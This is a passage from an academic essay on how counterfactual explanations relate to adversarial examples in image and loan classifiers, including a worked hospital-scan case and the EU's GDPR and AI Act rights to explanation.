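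Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. Plain Euclidean distance gave answers in which a student's race was 0.3 or −0.4, although the data allowed only 0 (white) and 1 (Black). They then restricted race to those two values and used the weighted distance. For one student, the new counterfactual raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and changed the race from Black to white. The counterfactuals changed the race of both Black students in the example, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. Counterfactuals that left race unchanged would not have shown that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.

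### The shared optimisation problem

To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance. In practice, they increase λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples by minimising c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). If we write x′ for x + r and divide by c, this becomes

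(1/c) · loss(x′, l) + ‖x′ − x‖.

Both formulas add a penalty for missing the desired output to a distance from the original, and 1/c does the job of λ. They differ in how they calculate the penalty and the distance. A program that finds loan counterfactuals would therefore probably return an adversarial example if someone gave it GoogLeNet, the panda and the target "gibbon". (The fast gradient sign method and PGD only search within a budget, so the picture they find isn't necessarily the closest.)

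This creates a puzzle:

1. Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are solutions to the same mathematical problem.
2. The statement about £45,000 helps to explain the bank's decision.
3. The altered panda doesn't help to explain why the network labelled the original "panda".

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call the contrast between the second and third statements "the explanatory divide". If all three statements are true, something outside the shared mathematics must account for the contrast.

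### Distance measures and impossible worlds

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many values, while a useful explanation changes only a few. Adversarial images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues concluded that researchers would need to understand that space better before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for images.

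Browne and Swift reject both differences. They cite an attack that changes only one pixel per picture, yet made a network mislabel most of the pictures in one study. The change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images also don't have to represent impossible worlds, because some still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

Freiesleben also questions whether a better distance measure would help. The two pandas look the same, so any measure that matched human judgment would put them very close together. The search would still find the altered panda before it found a picture of a real gibbon.

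The second difference is somewhat plausible if "impossible" means "very unlikely to occur by accident", because random noise almost never contains a pattern that fools the network. But a counterfactual doesn't have to be likely, and the applicant's £15,000 raise may not be either.

### Inputs that carry meaning

Browne and Swift think the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations comes from what the inputs mean. A list of pixel values and a list of facts about an applicant are the same kind of mathematical object, but people have a concept of income and can think about whether it should matter, while they have no such concept for the red value of pixel 40,112. A counterfactual that mentions race also explains a decision, even if it shows the decision was indefensible.

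On this view, explaining an image classifier requires finding meaningful quantities inside it. Browne and Swift imagine explaining that a network labelled a picture "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and that it would have chosen "car" if the activation had been 0.87. They acknowledge that few neurons respond to only one kind of thing, and mention one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

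Because of superposition, an attacker could also raise the hubcap neuron's value through unrelated features. The explanation would then report that value correctly but mislead anyone who took it to mean that the network had detected a hubcap.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that is part of an image generator and works through a layer of human-readable concepts. Users can switch these concepts on and off to see how the picture changes. This is close to what Browne and Swift wanted, but it explains a classifier designed for the purpose, and most existing classifiers have no such layer.

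Freiesleben objects that meaningful features can't distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, because adversarial examples also exist for data with such features. Researchers have attacked models that use tables of personal data by changing entries that experts consider irrelevant. Others have produced image counterfactuals that seem to make sense, and they did so without first finding concepts inside the network.

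### Misclassification

Freiesleben rejects the first premise, that the two are the same kind of object, and gives these definitions for a model f and an input x:

- An *alternative* is any input x′ that gets a different output, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An *adversarial* is an alternative within a distance ε of x that the model misclassifies.

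A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way people can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial. Not everyone uses the words this way. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds no single definition of a counterfactual and derives several types from different sets of axioms.

Suppose that people who earn at least £40,000 repay their loans, and that they are the only people who should get loans. An applicant earns £35,000, and ε is £10,000.

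| The bank lends from | Counterfactual | Adversarials |
|---|---|---|
| £38,000 | £38,000 | Every income from £38,000 to just under £40,000 |
| £40,000 | £40,000 | None |
| £42,000 | £42,000 | None |

The bank that lends from £40,000 is like the classifier in Freiesleben's main argument, which is always right. Such a classifier has counterfactuals, because somebody can redraw a 3 until it is a 9 and the label changes, but it has no adversarials, because it never makes a mistake. The two concepts therefore differ, even though one input can be both, like the £38,000 in the first row. The bank that lends from £42,000 also makes mistakes, but the people it wrongly refuses are not counterfactuals for another refused applicant, because they get the same decision.

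Freiesleben also explains why the search so often finds mistakes when the inputs are pictures. Training pictures fill a tiny part of the input space, and different classes are far apart, so the nearest point with another label is likely to lie where the network has had no training and is unreliable. Tables of personal data have fewer features with simpler relationships, and a distance measure that favours changing only a few features tends to keep those relationships intact.

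The perfect classifier shows that the definitions differ, but it doesn't fully solve the puzzle. For an ordinary network, the closest image to a panda photograph that gets a different label is usually one the network mislabels. That image is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, yet it explains very little, and the mislabeling can't be the whole reason. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, and the belief may be wrong. If a man trusts a stranger because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains his trust even though it is a bad reason to trust her.

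Using misclassification as the test also requires a correct label. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank uses a prediction to decide who gets a loan, there may be no independent fact for the decision to match. Freiesleben acknowledges that the account relies on true labels but has no formal theory of them, and suggests defining an adversarial example as a small change to causally irrelevant features, where the change alters the decision. But this may not work for pixels, since it is unclear whether a single pixel value is causally relevant to anything.

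The third premise becomes less convincing if we consider the three aims of counterfactual explanations separately. An adversarial example does little to help people understand a decision, because nobody can take in 150,528 small changes. It could be excellent for contesting a decision, since it shows that the result depended on something that shouldn't matter. As advice about what to change, it mainly helps people who want to cheat the classifier.

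### How similar are the methods in practice?

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) works out when the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues gives the same answer as two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool repeatedly moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary, and Carlini–Wagner minimises a weighted sum of a loss and a distance.

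Suppose that the model's score near x is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, that the label changes at a score of zero, and that all three methods use Euclidean distance. They then move x along the same line, and only the lengths differ:

- DeepFool: −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w
- Wachter and colleagues: −f(x) / (‖w‖² + λ) · w
- Carlini–Wagner: c · w

Here λ is the weight on the distance, so a small value means that reaching the boundary matters more. The first two methods coincide as λ approaches zero, and the third joins them when c = −f(x)/‖w‖². (The paper gives a different value for λ, ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), but this doesn't follow from its own formula.)

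For example, if w is (3, 4) and the score is −10, DeepFool moves the input by (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2. With λ = 1, Wachter and colleagues' method moves it by about (1.15, 1.54), a distance of 1.92, which leaves it just short of the boundary.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved upper limits on how far apart the solutions can be, and no result on real data exceeded them. Staying within the limits is weak evidence that the solutions are similar, because the limits can be very loose. In the example above, the limit is 48 and the actual difference is 0.08.

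Their direct comparisons are more informative. The Adult dataset describes 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS dataset describes 10,000 criminal defendants, and the model predicts whether to release them on bail. For each person, the researchers ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then correlated the rankings. Two of the methods, the explanation method C-CHVAE and the attack NAE, search using a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic data. The table gives the average correlations for neural networks.

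| Attack | COMPAS: Wachter and colleagues | COMPAS: C-CHVAE | Adult: Wachter and colleagues | Adult: C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The explanation method of Wachter and colleagues agreed better with the two gradient-based attacks than C-CHVAE, another explanation method, did. C-CHVAE agreed almost perfectly with the NAE attack. Agreement depended on how a method searched, not on whether its inventors called it an explanation or an attack. C-CHVAE and NAE have identical objectives if they use the same generative model and every feature may change.

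The design of the test made agreement more likely, though. Every method used Euclidean distance, which removed one of the two differences that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The methods could also change every feature, including ones such as age that an applicant can't change at will. The methods nearly coincided under these conditions, but a bank that chose its distance and changeable features carefully might give quite different explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues are still right to ask whether decision-makers who issue counterfactual explanations are helping people to trick their own models.

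### Reasons that guarantee a decision

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, connects the two fields through a different kind of explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a decision whatever values the other features take. It defines a counterexample as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different decision.

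Suppose a bank asks three yes-or-no questions and lends to anyone who has a job and also has savings or a guarantor. There are two explanations for a loan:

- job = yes, savings = yes
- job = yes, guarantor = yes

And there are two counterexamples:

- job = no
- savings = no, guarantor = no

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise an applicant could match both, and the bank would have to lend and refuse at once. You can work out either list from the other. You get the counterexamples by reversing one value from each explanation and discarding any resulting set that contains a smaller one. Reversing "job" breaks both explanations. If you leave "job" alone, you have to reverse both "savings" and "guarantor".

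Ignatiev and colleagues construct what they call an adversarial example by making the fewest changes to a real applicant's answers needed to match a counterexample. For an applicant who answers yes to everything, matching "job = no" takes one change and matching the other counterexample takes two, so the adversarial example is the same person without a job. But the bank makes no mistake when it refuses that person, so Freiesleben would call this example a counterfactual. The duality therefore doesn't settle their disagreement.

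Ignatiev and colleagues tested the theory on a network that distinguished handwritten 5s from 6s. For one 5, they allowed only 20 pixels to vary, each either black or white. They found 20 explanations of one pixel each, so fixing any one of those pixels at black guaranteed the label "5". The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, which changed the label to "6". The method is hard to apply to photographs because each step can take a very long time and the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

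*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) adapts the duality to changes within a fixed distance of one input, which is closer to a perturbation budget. In the linear panda classifier example from earlier, the picture starts with a score of 0.6, and changing one of its 150,528 values within a budget of 2/255 lowers the score by at most about 0.0000078. An attacker therefore needs to change about 76,500 values to change the label. Fixing about 74,000 values would guarantee "panda", because too few would remain for the attacker to change. Since all the weights are the same size, any 74,000 would do. Those fixed values are a complete and correct reason for the label, but they wouldn't help anybody understand why the picture counts as a panda.

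### Two extra pets

Freiesleben describes a loan applicant whose bank asks, among other things, how many pets she has. She claims two more than she has and gets the loan. Freiesleben treats this as an adversarial example because nothing about her has changed except an answer she probably won't have to prove.

Neither of the differences that Wachter and colleagues propose would separate this case from an ordinary counterfactual, because only one answer has changed and owning two more pets is possible. Browne and Swift would have to call it an explanation, because everyone knows what a pet is. It is a revealing explanation, since it shows that the bank's decisions depend on something that probably has nothing to do with repayment.

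For Freiesleben, whether the new form is an adversarial example depends on whether the applicant should have got the loan. If she shouldn't have, the bank has misclassified the form, and it is an adversarial example. But if she would have repaid, the bank was wrong to refuse her and her lie leads to the correct decision. The form then isn't an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, even though she has deceived the bank. An honest applicant who really owned two more pets could submit the same form. The lie is a mismatch between the form and the applicant's life, so comparing the two forms can't reveal it.

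An applicant who is told "you would have got the loan with two more pets" can use that statement to understand the decision, to support a complaint or to work out how to cheat.

### A realistic seven

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into an image that an ordinary network would label "7". Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original. The second method, adapted from an attack, produced one that looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, produced an image much more like a real 7, because it searched with a generative model that had learned what digits look like. The network labelled all three images "7" with very high confidence.

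Somebody who saw only the realistic 7 might conclude that the network distinguishes 9s from 7s by the loop at the top. The nearly unchanged 9 shows that the label can flip while the loop is still there. The search that produced the realistic 7 misses this because the generative model steers it away from pictures that don't look like digits. The resulting picture is a plausible 7 according to the generative model, and the classifier labels it "7", but the classifier may have had little influence on its shape.

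By Freiesleben's definitions, the realistic 7 isn't an adversarial example, because its label is right. It also isn't a counterfactual if we measure distance in pixels, because pictures much closer to the original also get the label "7".

Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish a plausible counterfactual, which resembles real examples of the new class, from a faithful one, which is consistent with what the model has learned about that class. Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict badly, since a faithful counterfactual for an ordinary network might look like noise, as the "cats" that Salvatore and colleagues sampled did.

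Newer methods for photographs mostly use diffusion models and face the same problem. *Back to the Feature* (2025) reports that a classifier without adversarial training often guides a diffusion model towards meaningless noise. Adding a second, robust classifier makes the changes to the image more meaningful, but they then depend on that classifier too. The ACE method starts from an adversarial search and, according to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), filters the gradients through a diffusion model to avoid adversarial directions. The filtering makes better pictures but removes the evidence that the classifier has such directions.

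Realistic counterfactuals can still expose some faults. In an example from the same 2025 paper, a classifier stopped labelling a person "blond" when the hair became darker, but also when the person gained a beard. A generative model can draw a beard, so realistic counterfactuals can reveal this mistaken association, though they would probably not reveal a dependence on faint patterns.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a faster method that works directly on pixels, and reports state-of-the-art results for realism and for changing the label to the chosen class. Neither measure establishes that an explanation is faithful. A program that replaced the panda with a convincing gibbon would do well on both with almost any decent classifier, but would reveal very little about how the classifiers differed.

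Another approach is to change the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when they don't resemble real examples of the new class. They also use the unfinished counterfactuals from partway through each search as adversarial examples. This training made the final counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible by their measure and improved the models' robustness. For a classifier without such training, it would be more honest to show both the realistic 7 and the nearly unchanged 9.

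## Whether a decision on an adversarial pair can be explained

A counterfactual explanation deals with one decision. The woman who finds out that her colleague got the loan the bank refused her wants an explanation that deals with two. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions, and hers is among them:

- What were the main factors in the decision? In a custody case, for example, people may want to confirm that the judge considered the child's interests.
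- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This matters most when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses.
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may let income settle a loan application, but it shouldn't rely on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases.

An explanation here means a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer work out how much a given input mattered.

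### When people can demand reasons

Explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession asks this of new doctors and not of experienced ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people expect an explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree:

- The decision affected somebody else. An investor who loses her own savings owes nobody an account of her strategy, but one who loses a client's money may.
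- It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, usually because someone could get compensation or future decisions could improve. A casino gains nothing from hearing why a gambler made a winning bet at roulette.
- There is some reason to suspect a mistake. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. The decision-maker may have something to gain from deciding badly. Or the outcome may make no sense, for instance because two apparently identical people got different decisions.

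If the harm is serious, people may demand an explanation on weaker evidence of a mistake. American courts work similarly. A plaintiff generally has to show an injury the court could remedy and present evidence that something went wrong. The defendant must then give an innocent explanation or concede the error.

### The case that AI systems can comply

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that AI systems can mostly meet these demands, because explanation doesn't require transparency. A witness can explain her actions without a record of the signals in her neurons. Similarly, an auditor can find out whether race affected a loan decision by resubmitting the application with only the race changed and seeing whether the decision changes, without access to the bank's program.

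They propose a second program that does the explaining. For an input x, it produces a rule e_x that people can read, such as "refuse if income is below £40,000", and that predicts what the system f will do. The rule has local counterfactual faithfulness if its predictions stay right when x changes slightly:

e_x(z) = f(z) for every input z close to x.

When a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because of her income, she can reasonably expect to get the loan if her income rises. People don't expect the same explanation to hold for a very different applicant.

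The argument that this is feasible has four steps:

1. Developers train systems to have fairly simple decision boundaries, so tiny changes to an input don't change the output in large and chaotic ways.
2. An investigator can therefore find the deciding factors by varying the inputs and seeing which variations have the greatest effect.
3. Anyone can check the resulting explanation by testing whether it still predicts the output after small changes.
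4. Developers can translate raw inputs, such as pixel values, into terms people use.

The paper never mentions adversarial examples. Its closest remark is the one about tiny changes, for which it cites works from 1992 and 2012, both from before Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. It therefore does not address how well the argument works for a classifier that has adversarial examples.

### Trying it on the pandas

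Developers want small changes to have small effects, but they mostly haven't achieved this with image classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-50, for example, has a robust accuracy of zero on ImageNet. Random changes of the same size rarely matter, so the claim that small changes have small effects looks true when tested with noise. It may well be true for a loan model with a dozen inputs.

Looking for the deciding factors also works better on a loan form than on a photograph. In the linear panda classifier, tens of thousands of pixel values had to change before the label did, so changing any one of them alone would not have changed the decision.

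The faithfulness check is sound, and an adversarial example is the kind of nearby input that can expose an unfaithful explanation. But random testing is unlikely to find one, because random patterns almost never flip the linear classifier's label. The explanation "panda, because of the black eye patches" would therefore pass nearly every random check.

The two panda images are close whether closeness is measured in pixels or by the factors that people recognise. The paper may have the second measure in mind, since its example of a small change is changing an applicant's race. By that measure the distance between the images is zero.

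### Why no visible reason fits both pictures

Let v(x) be a description of picture x in the terms that an explanation may use, such as the shape of the ears and the colour of the fur. An explanation that relies only on those terms is a rule of the form e(x) = g(v(x)), where g turns a description into a predicted label. Now take an adversarial pair, x and x′, with the same description:

1. Since v(x) = v(x′), the rule predicts the same label for both pictures: e(x) = e(x′).
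2. The classifier gives them different labels: f(x) ≠ f(x′).
3. So e(x) ≠ f(x) or e(x′) ≠ f(x′).

The explanation is wrong about at least one of the two pictures, x and x′. Giving each picture its own explanation doesn't help, because a rule that is right about one picture predicts the same label for the other and is wrong there. Each rule can account for its own picture, but neither is locally faithful.

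The proof works for any rule g and any classifier. It requires only that the explanation's terms leave out the difference between the two pictures, even if people can see it. At 8/255 many people notice that a photograph has been altered, but the panda's ears are still round, so an explanation about ears still fails. An explanation that mentioned the grain instead would have to distinguish grain that changes the label from grain that doesn't, and the two can look much alike, as with the upside-down perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used for comparison.

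Robust accuracy therefore limits how often an explanation in visible terms can be faithful. Even for the leading ImageNet classifier in May 2026, the standard search found adversarial examples for about a quarter of the photographs that the classifier gets right. If changes of up to 4/255 don't alter the description of what is visible, no explanation in visible terms can be faithful across all such changes for any of those photographs. The same is true of every photograph that the ordinary ResNet-50 got right in the test.

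### Two copies of a chest scan

Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort chest scans into "clear" and "suspicious". A scan file may record 4,096 shades of grey, while a screen that shows 256 has to display about 16 recorded shades as one. Someone who changes pixels without moving any of them out of its group of 16 alters the file but not the picture on the screen. (A radiologist who turned up the contrast might see a difference.)

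In both images, the radiologist sees a round, smooth-edged nodule 5 mm wide in the upper part of the right lung. The network correctly labels the original "clear" but labels the altered copy "suspicious". The hospital relies on the altered copy, and the patient has an unnecessary biopsy that injures her lung.

She meets all the conditions for demanding reasons. The decision harmed her, she could seek compensation, and two apparently identical scans got different labels. The hospital might offer any of these explanations:

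| Explanation | Label it predicts for both copies | Copy it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules under 6 mm are clear | Clear | Altered |
| Nodules in the upper lung are suspicious | Suspicious | Original |
| Nodules in the upper lung are suspicious unless the edge is smooth | Clear | Altered |

Adding detail to the explanation doesn't help, because both copies share every detail the radiologist can add. Yet a doctor can sensibly consider a nodule's position in the lung, so a patient who saw only the altered copy and heard that her nodule was suspicious because of its position would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

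This is a particular case of a wider problem with explanations in disputes. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examine programs that explain single decisions after the fact, mainly decisions based on tables of personal data. They argue that such explanations are so ambiguous that a bank expecting a challenge can pick the one that suits it without anybody noticing. (By "adversarial" they mean that the two sides have opposing interests, so the title has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

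With an adversarial pair, the patient's lawyer could show that the hospital's explanation about position fails on the original scan. But once the lawyer has both files and both labels, the explanation hardly matters. Bordt and colleagues make a similar point about testing in general, arguing that in typical cases an examiner would do better to test the decisions directly.

The hospital could still give a completely accurate account by handing over the weights, both files and every step of the calculation. That would be full transparency, but it wouldn't give the patient an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues separated transparency from explanation to show that people can have an explanation without seeing inside a system, and the scan shows that the reverse is also possible.

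### Turning pixels into words

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recognise that translating pixel values into human terms is a key technical challenge. They expect relatively few difficulties when a law specifies the relevant terms in advance, because developers can then train the system on examples of each. Lawsuits are harder because the relevant terms often emerge only afterwards. Counterfactuals can also be hard to construct. For example, to show that a face-recognition security system doesn't discriminate by gender, one would need a second face that was similar in every way except gender.

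Adversarial pairs may remain a problem even with more examples, because the translator would probably be an image network too. Suppose the hospital adds a translator that reports the size, edge and position of each nodule. If it gives the same report for both copies, the proof applies, and the report can't explain why the labels differ. If it reports a smooth edge on the original and a jagged edge on the altered copy, then "suspicious, because of the jagged edge" correctly describes how the system reached its label, even though the nodule doesn't have a jagged edge.

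Tracing the different decisions to a faulty edge detector is still useful, because it tells a hospital where to look. It explains the error much as a witness explains her mistake by saying she misheard a word. But the edge detector produced different outputs for two scans that look the same, and that difference also needs explaining. If the detector also works on pixels, explaining its outputs raises the same problem as explaining the classifier's decisions.

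The hospital could avoid this by having a radiologist measure the nodule and using a published rule to turn her measurements into a label. Both copies would then get the same label, because the rule never receives the pixels. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to allow the operator of a black box any discretion has to forbid black boxes and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models. But a network may detect real signs of disease in scans that radiologists have no words for, and a rule based on their measurements would miss them.

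### Faithful in most cases

Doshi-Velez and colleagues would allow some decisions to lack a faithful explanation. Anyone can count how often an explanation system correctly predicts the AI system's decisions, so a regulator could require it to do so in a certain proportion of cases, or in certain contexts. The AI system could then use more complex logic for the few cases that need it.

This is a good answer for routine use, where nobody calculates adversarial perturbations for the scans. An explanation that stayed correct under normal variation, such as small differences in the patient's position or scanner noise, would be useful to doctors, and a score of 99% on such changes would be reassuring.

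This answer is much weaker in a dispute, because the decisions people dispute aren't a random sample. People are most likely to complain when two similar-looking cases get different decisions, which is also when a visible explanation is most likely to fail. Someone who profits from wrong labels can also produce such cases deliberately. A regulator who set a required proportion would have to specify which changes to test, including changes calculated to alter the classifier's decision.

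### Doctors and juries

People can't always explain their own perceptual judgments either. A radiologist may be sure that a shadow looks wrong without being able to say why. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they give reasons afterwards. They recommend that, for now, the law hold AI systems to a standard of explanation similar to the one for people. They want to prevent people from using AI systems to avoid explaining decisions, without making developers provide explanations that the law would never require of a person.

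By that standard, the hospital wouldn't have to explain how its network recognises a nodule. But a doctor who had called the same scan both clear and suspicious would have to admit that one reading was a mistake, and the hospital can admit the same of its network. A defendant with no innocent explanation must concede the error, so demanding reasons can hold someone to account even when no reasons exist. The patient still gets no assurance about the next scan, because an attacker who has found a way to fool the network can use it again, whereas a doctor's inconsistency is haphazard.

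Juries are a harder comparison. Nobody can compel an American jury to explain why it believed a witness, even though its verdict may ruin someone's life. One justification is that jurors who had to answer to the public might choose the popular verdict over the correct one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that AI systems don't feel social pressure, so they don't need this protection.

Another justification is that allowing challenges to verdicts would slow down the courts and weaken public confidence in trials. This could also apply to AI systems, because if producing an adversarial pair were enough to challenge a decision, almost anybody could challenge almost any decision by an ordinary image classifier. A court could reasonably ask for some evidence that the fault affected the actual case, as the fault did when the hospital relied on the altered scan.

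The law also treats judges differently from juries. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons, so that the defendant can find and challenge mistakes. A decision to operate on someone seems closer to a judge's sentence than to a jury's verdict, because the patient also needs to be able to find mistakes.

### Blaming the alteration

The two scans got different labels because someone altered one of them, and for some purposes that explanation is enough. A bank that lent money because of a forged payslip can reasonably explain the loan to its auditors by pointing to the forgery. If a clinic altered the scan to sell a biopsy, the clinic deserves most of the blame, whatever the network's faults.

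The fact that the scan was altered is a poor explanation of its label. The rule "altered scans are suspicious" would make bad predictions, because most alterations of that size leave the label unchanged. The correct explanation is that this particular alteration changed the label, but describing that alteration requires the list of pixel values.

The payslip comparison also supports the hospital less than it seems to. A good forgery would deceive a careful clerk because it changes the evidence the clerk is supposed to rely on, but the altered scan wouldn't have deceived the radiologist, who saw the same harmless nodule on both copies.

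Sometimes there may be no attacker. If a scan lies very close to the decision boundary, saving it in another file format might change its label. Saying that "the image had been altered" would then mean only that the two files were different. Whether the maker should have protected the network against such changes is a separate legal question.

### Accountability without reasons

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe explanation as one tool among several, including records of performance. If an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, that can justify using it without an explanation of each landing. Statistics can also reveal discrimination that no single case would show. But they can't be used to assign blame for a particular decision, because a network that is right about 98% of scans may still have been wrong about the scan in question.

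Mathematical guarantees can also replace explanations, as they do for encryption, which people trust because of proofs. The equivalent for an image classifier is a certificate, a proof that no change to the image within a set budget will change the label. Within that budget, no adversarial pair can contradict a visible explanation. The drawback is lower accuracy. The certified network for CIFAR-10 mislabels more than half of ordinary pictures, an error rate no hospital would accept.

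Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for an injury even if no one proves it acted wrongly. American product law applies this rule to badly designed products because manufacturers have the resources and expertise to test them and consumers presumably don't. The same reasoning fits adversarial pairs fairly well, since makers of image networks can run attacks that patients can't. If a court treated the network as a defective product, the patient could recover damages without an explanation of the label, though damages are less useful to someone who mainly wants a decision reversed.

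These alternatives work best when somebody eventually learns the right answer, as doctors often do with a suspicious nodule. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation for problems that nobody can fully specify, where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong. Many such decisions, including loans, depend on facts already in human terms, so the proof is less of a problem there. The worst case is a system that judges pictures with no agreed way to check the result, such as a program that scores job applicants from interview videos. The applicants have a strong claim to reasons, but the reasons they get could easily be wrong.

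### Rights to an explanation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

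Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71, in the law's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals guide interpretation and aren't binding on their own. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, read these provisions as an implicit right to an explanation.

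The EU's Court of Justice made that right much more definite on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result.

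For a credit score, this is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it should work reasonably well. For a scan or an interview video, the smallest variation that changes the result may be thousands of tiny changes to pixel values, which are no easier to understand than a formula. People would understand a variation such as a smaller nodule, but the result may not have depended on it. The judgment doesn't address this problem, which would rarely arise with a credit score.

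The right chiefly concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so it may not help a patient whose radiologist makes the final decision. But the human involvement has to be real. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first compromise draft by the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026)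 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two adopt a new text.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation of some decisions. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

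Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and the main duties for those systems. Systems already on the market by then will generally stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

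Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 expressly requires an organisation to explain why it decided a similar case differently, so someone who had found an adversarial pair would have to raise it while contesting the decision. The job applicant with the video interview should eventually be able to use Article 86 for her own case. The patient probably won't be able to, because diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk as a medical device under Annex I, and Article 86 covers only Annex III.

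## What feature attributions say about an adversarial pair

A right to know the main elements of a decision is only useful if somebody can work out what they were. Bordt and colleagues note that many researchers suggest using feature attributions and counterfactual explanations for this. A feature attribution assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For a loan application, a missed payment might add 12 points of risk and a steady job might subtract 5. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or patches, and the numbers usually appear as a heat map that is brightest over the parts that contributed most to the label.

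### Four ways to calculate the shares

A gradient map is the simplest kind. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular picture I₀ its score for class c is roughly

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b,

where w is the list of slopes of the score at I₀. The map shows the size of each slope, using the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The fast gradient sign method uses almost the same list, with slopes of the loss in place of slopes of the score. An attacker keeps the signs and throws away the sizes, while a gradient map does the opposite.

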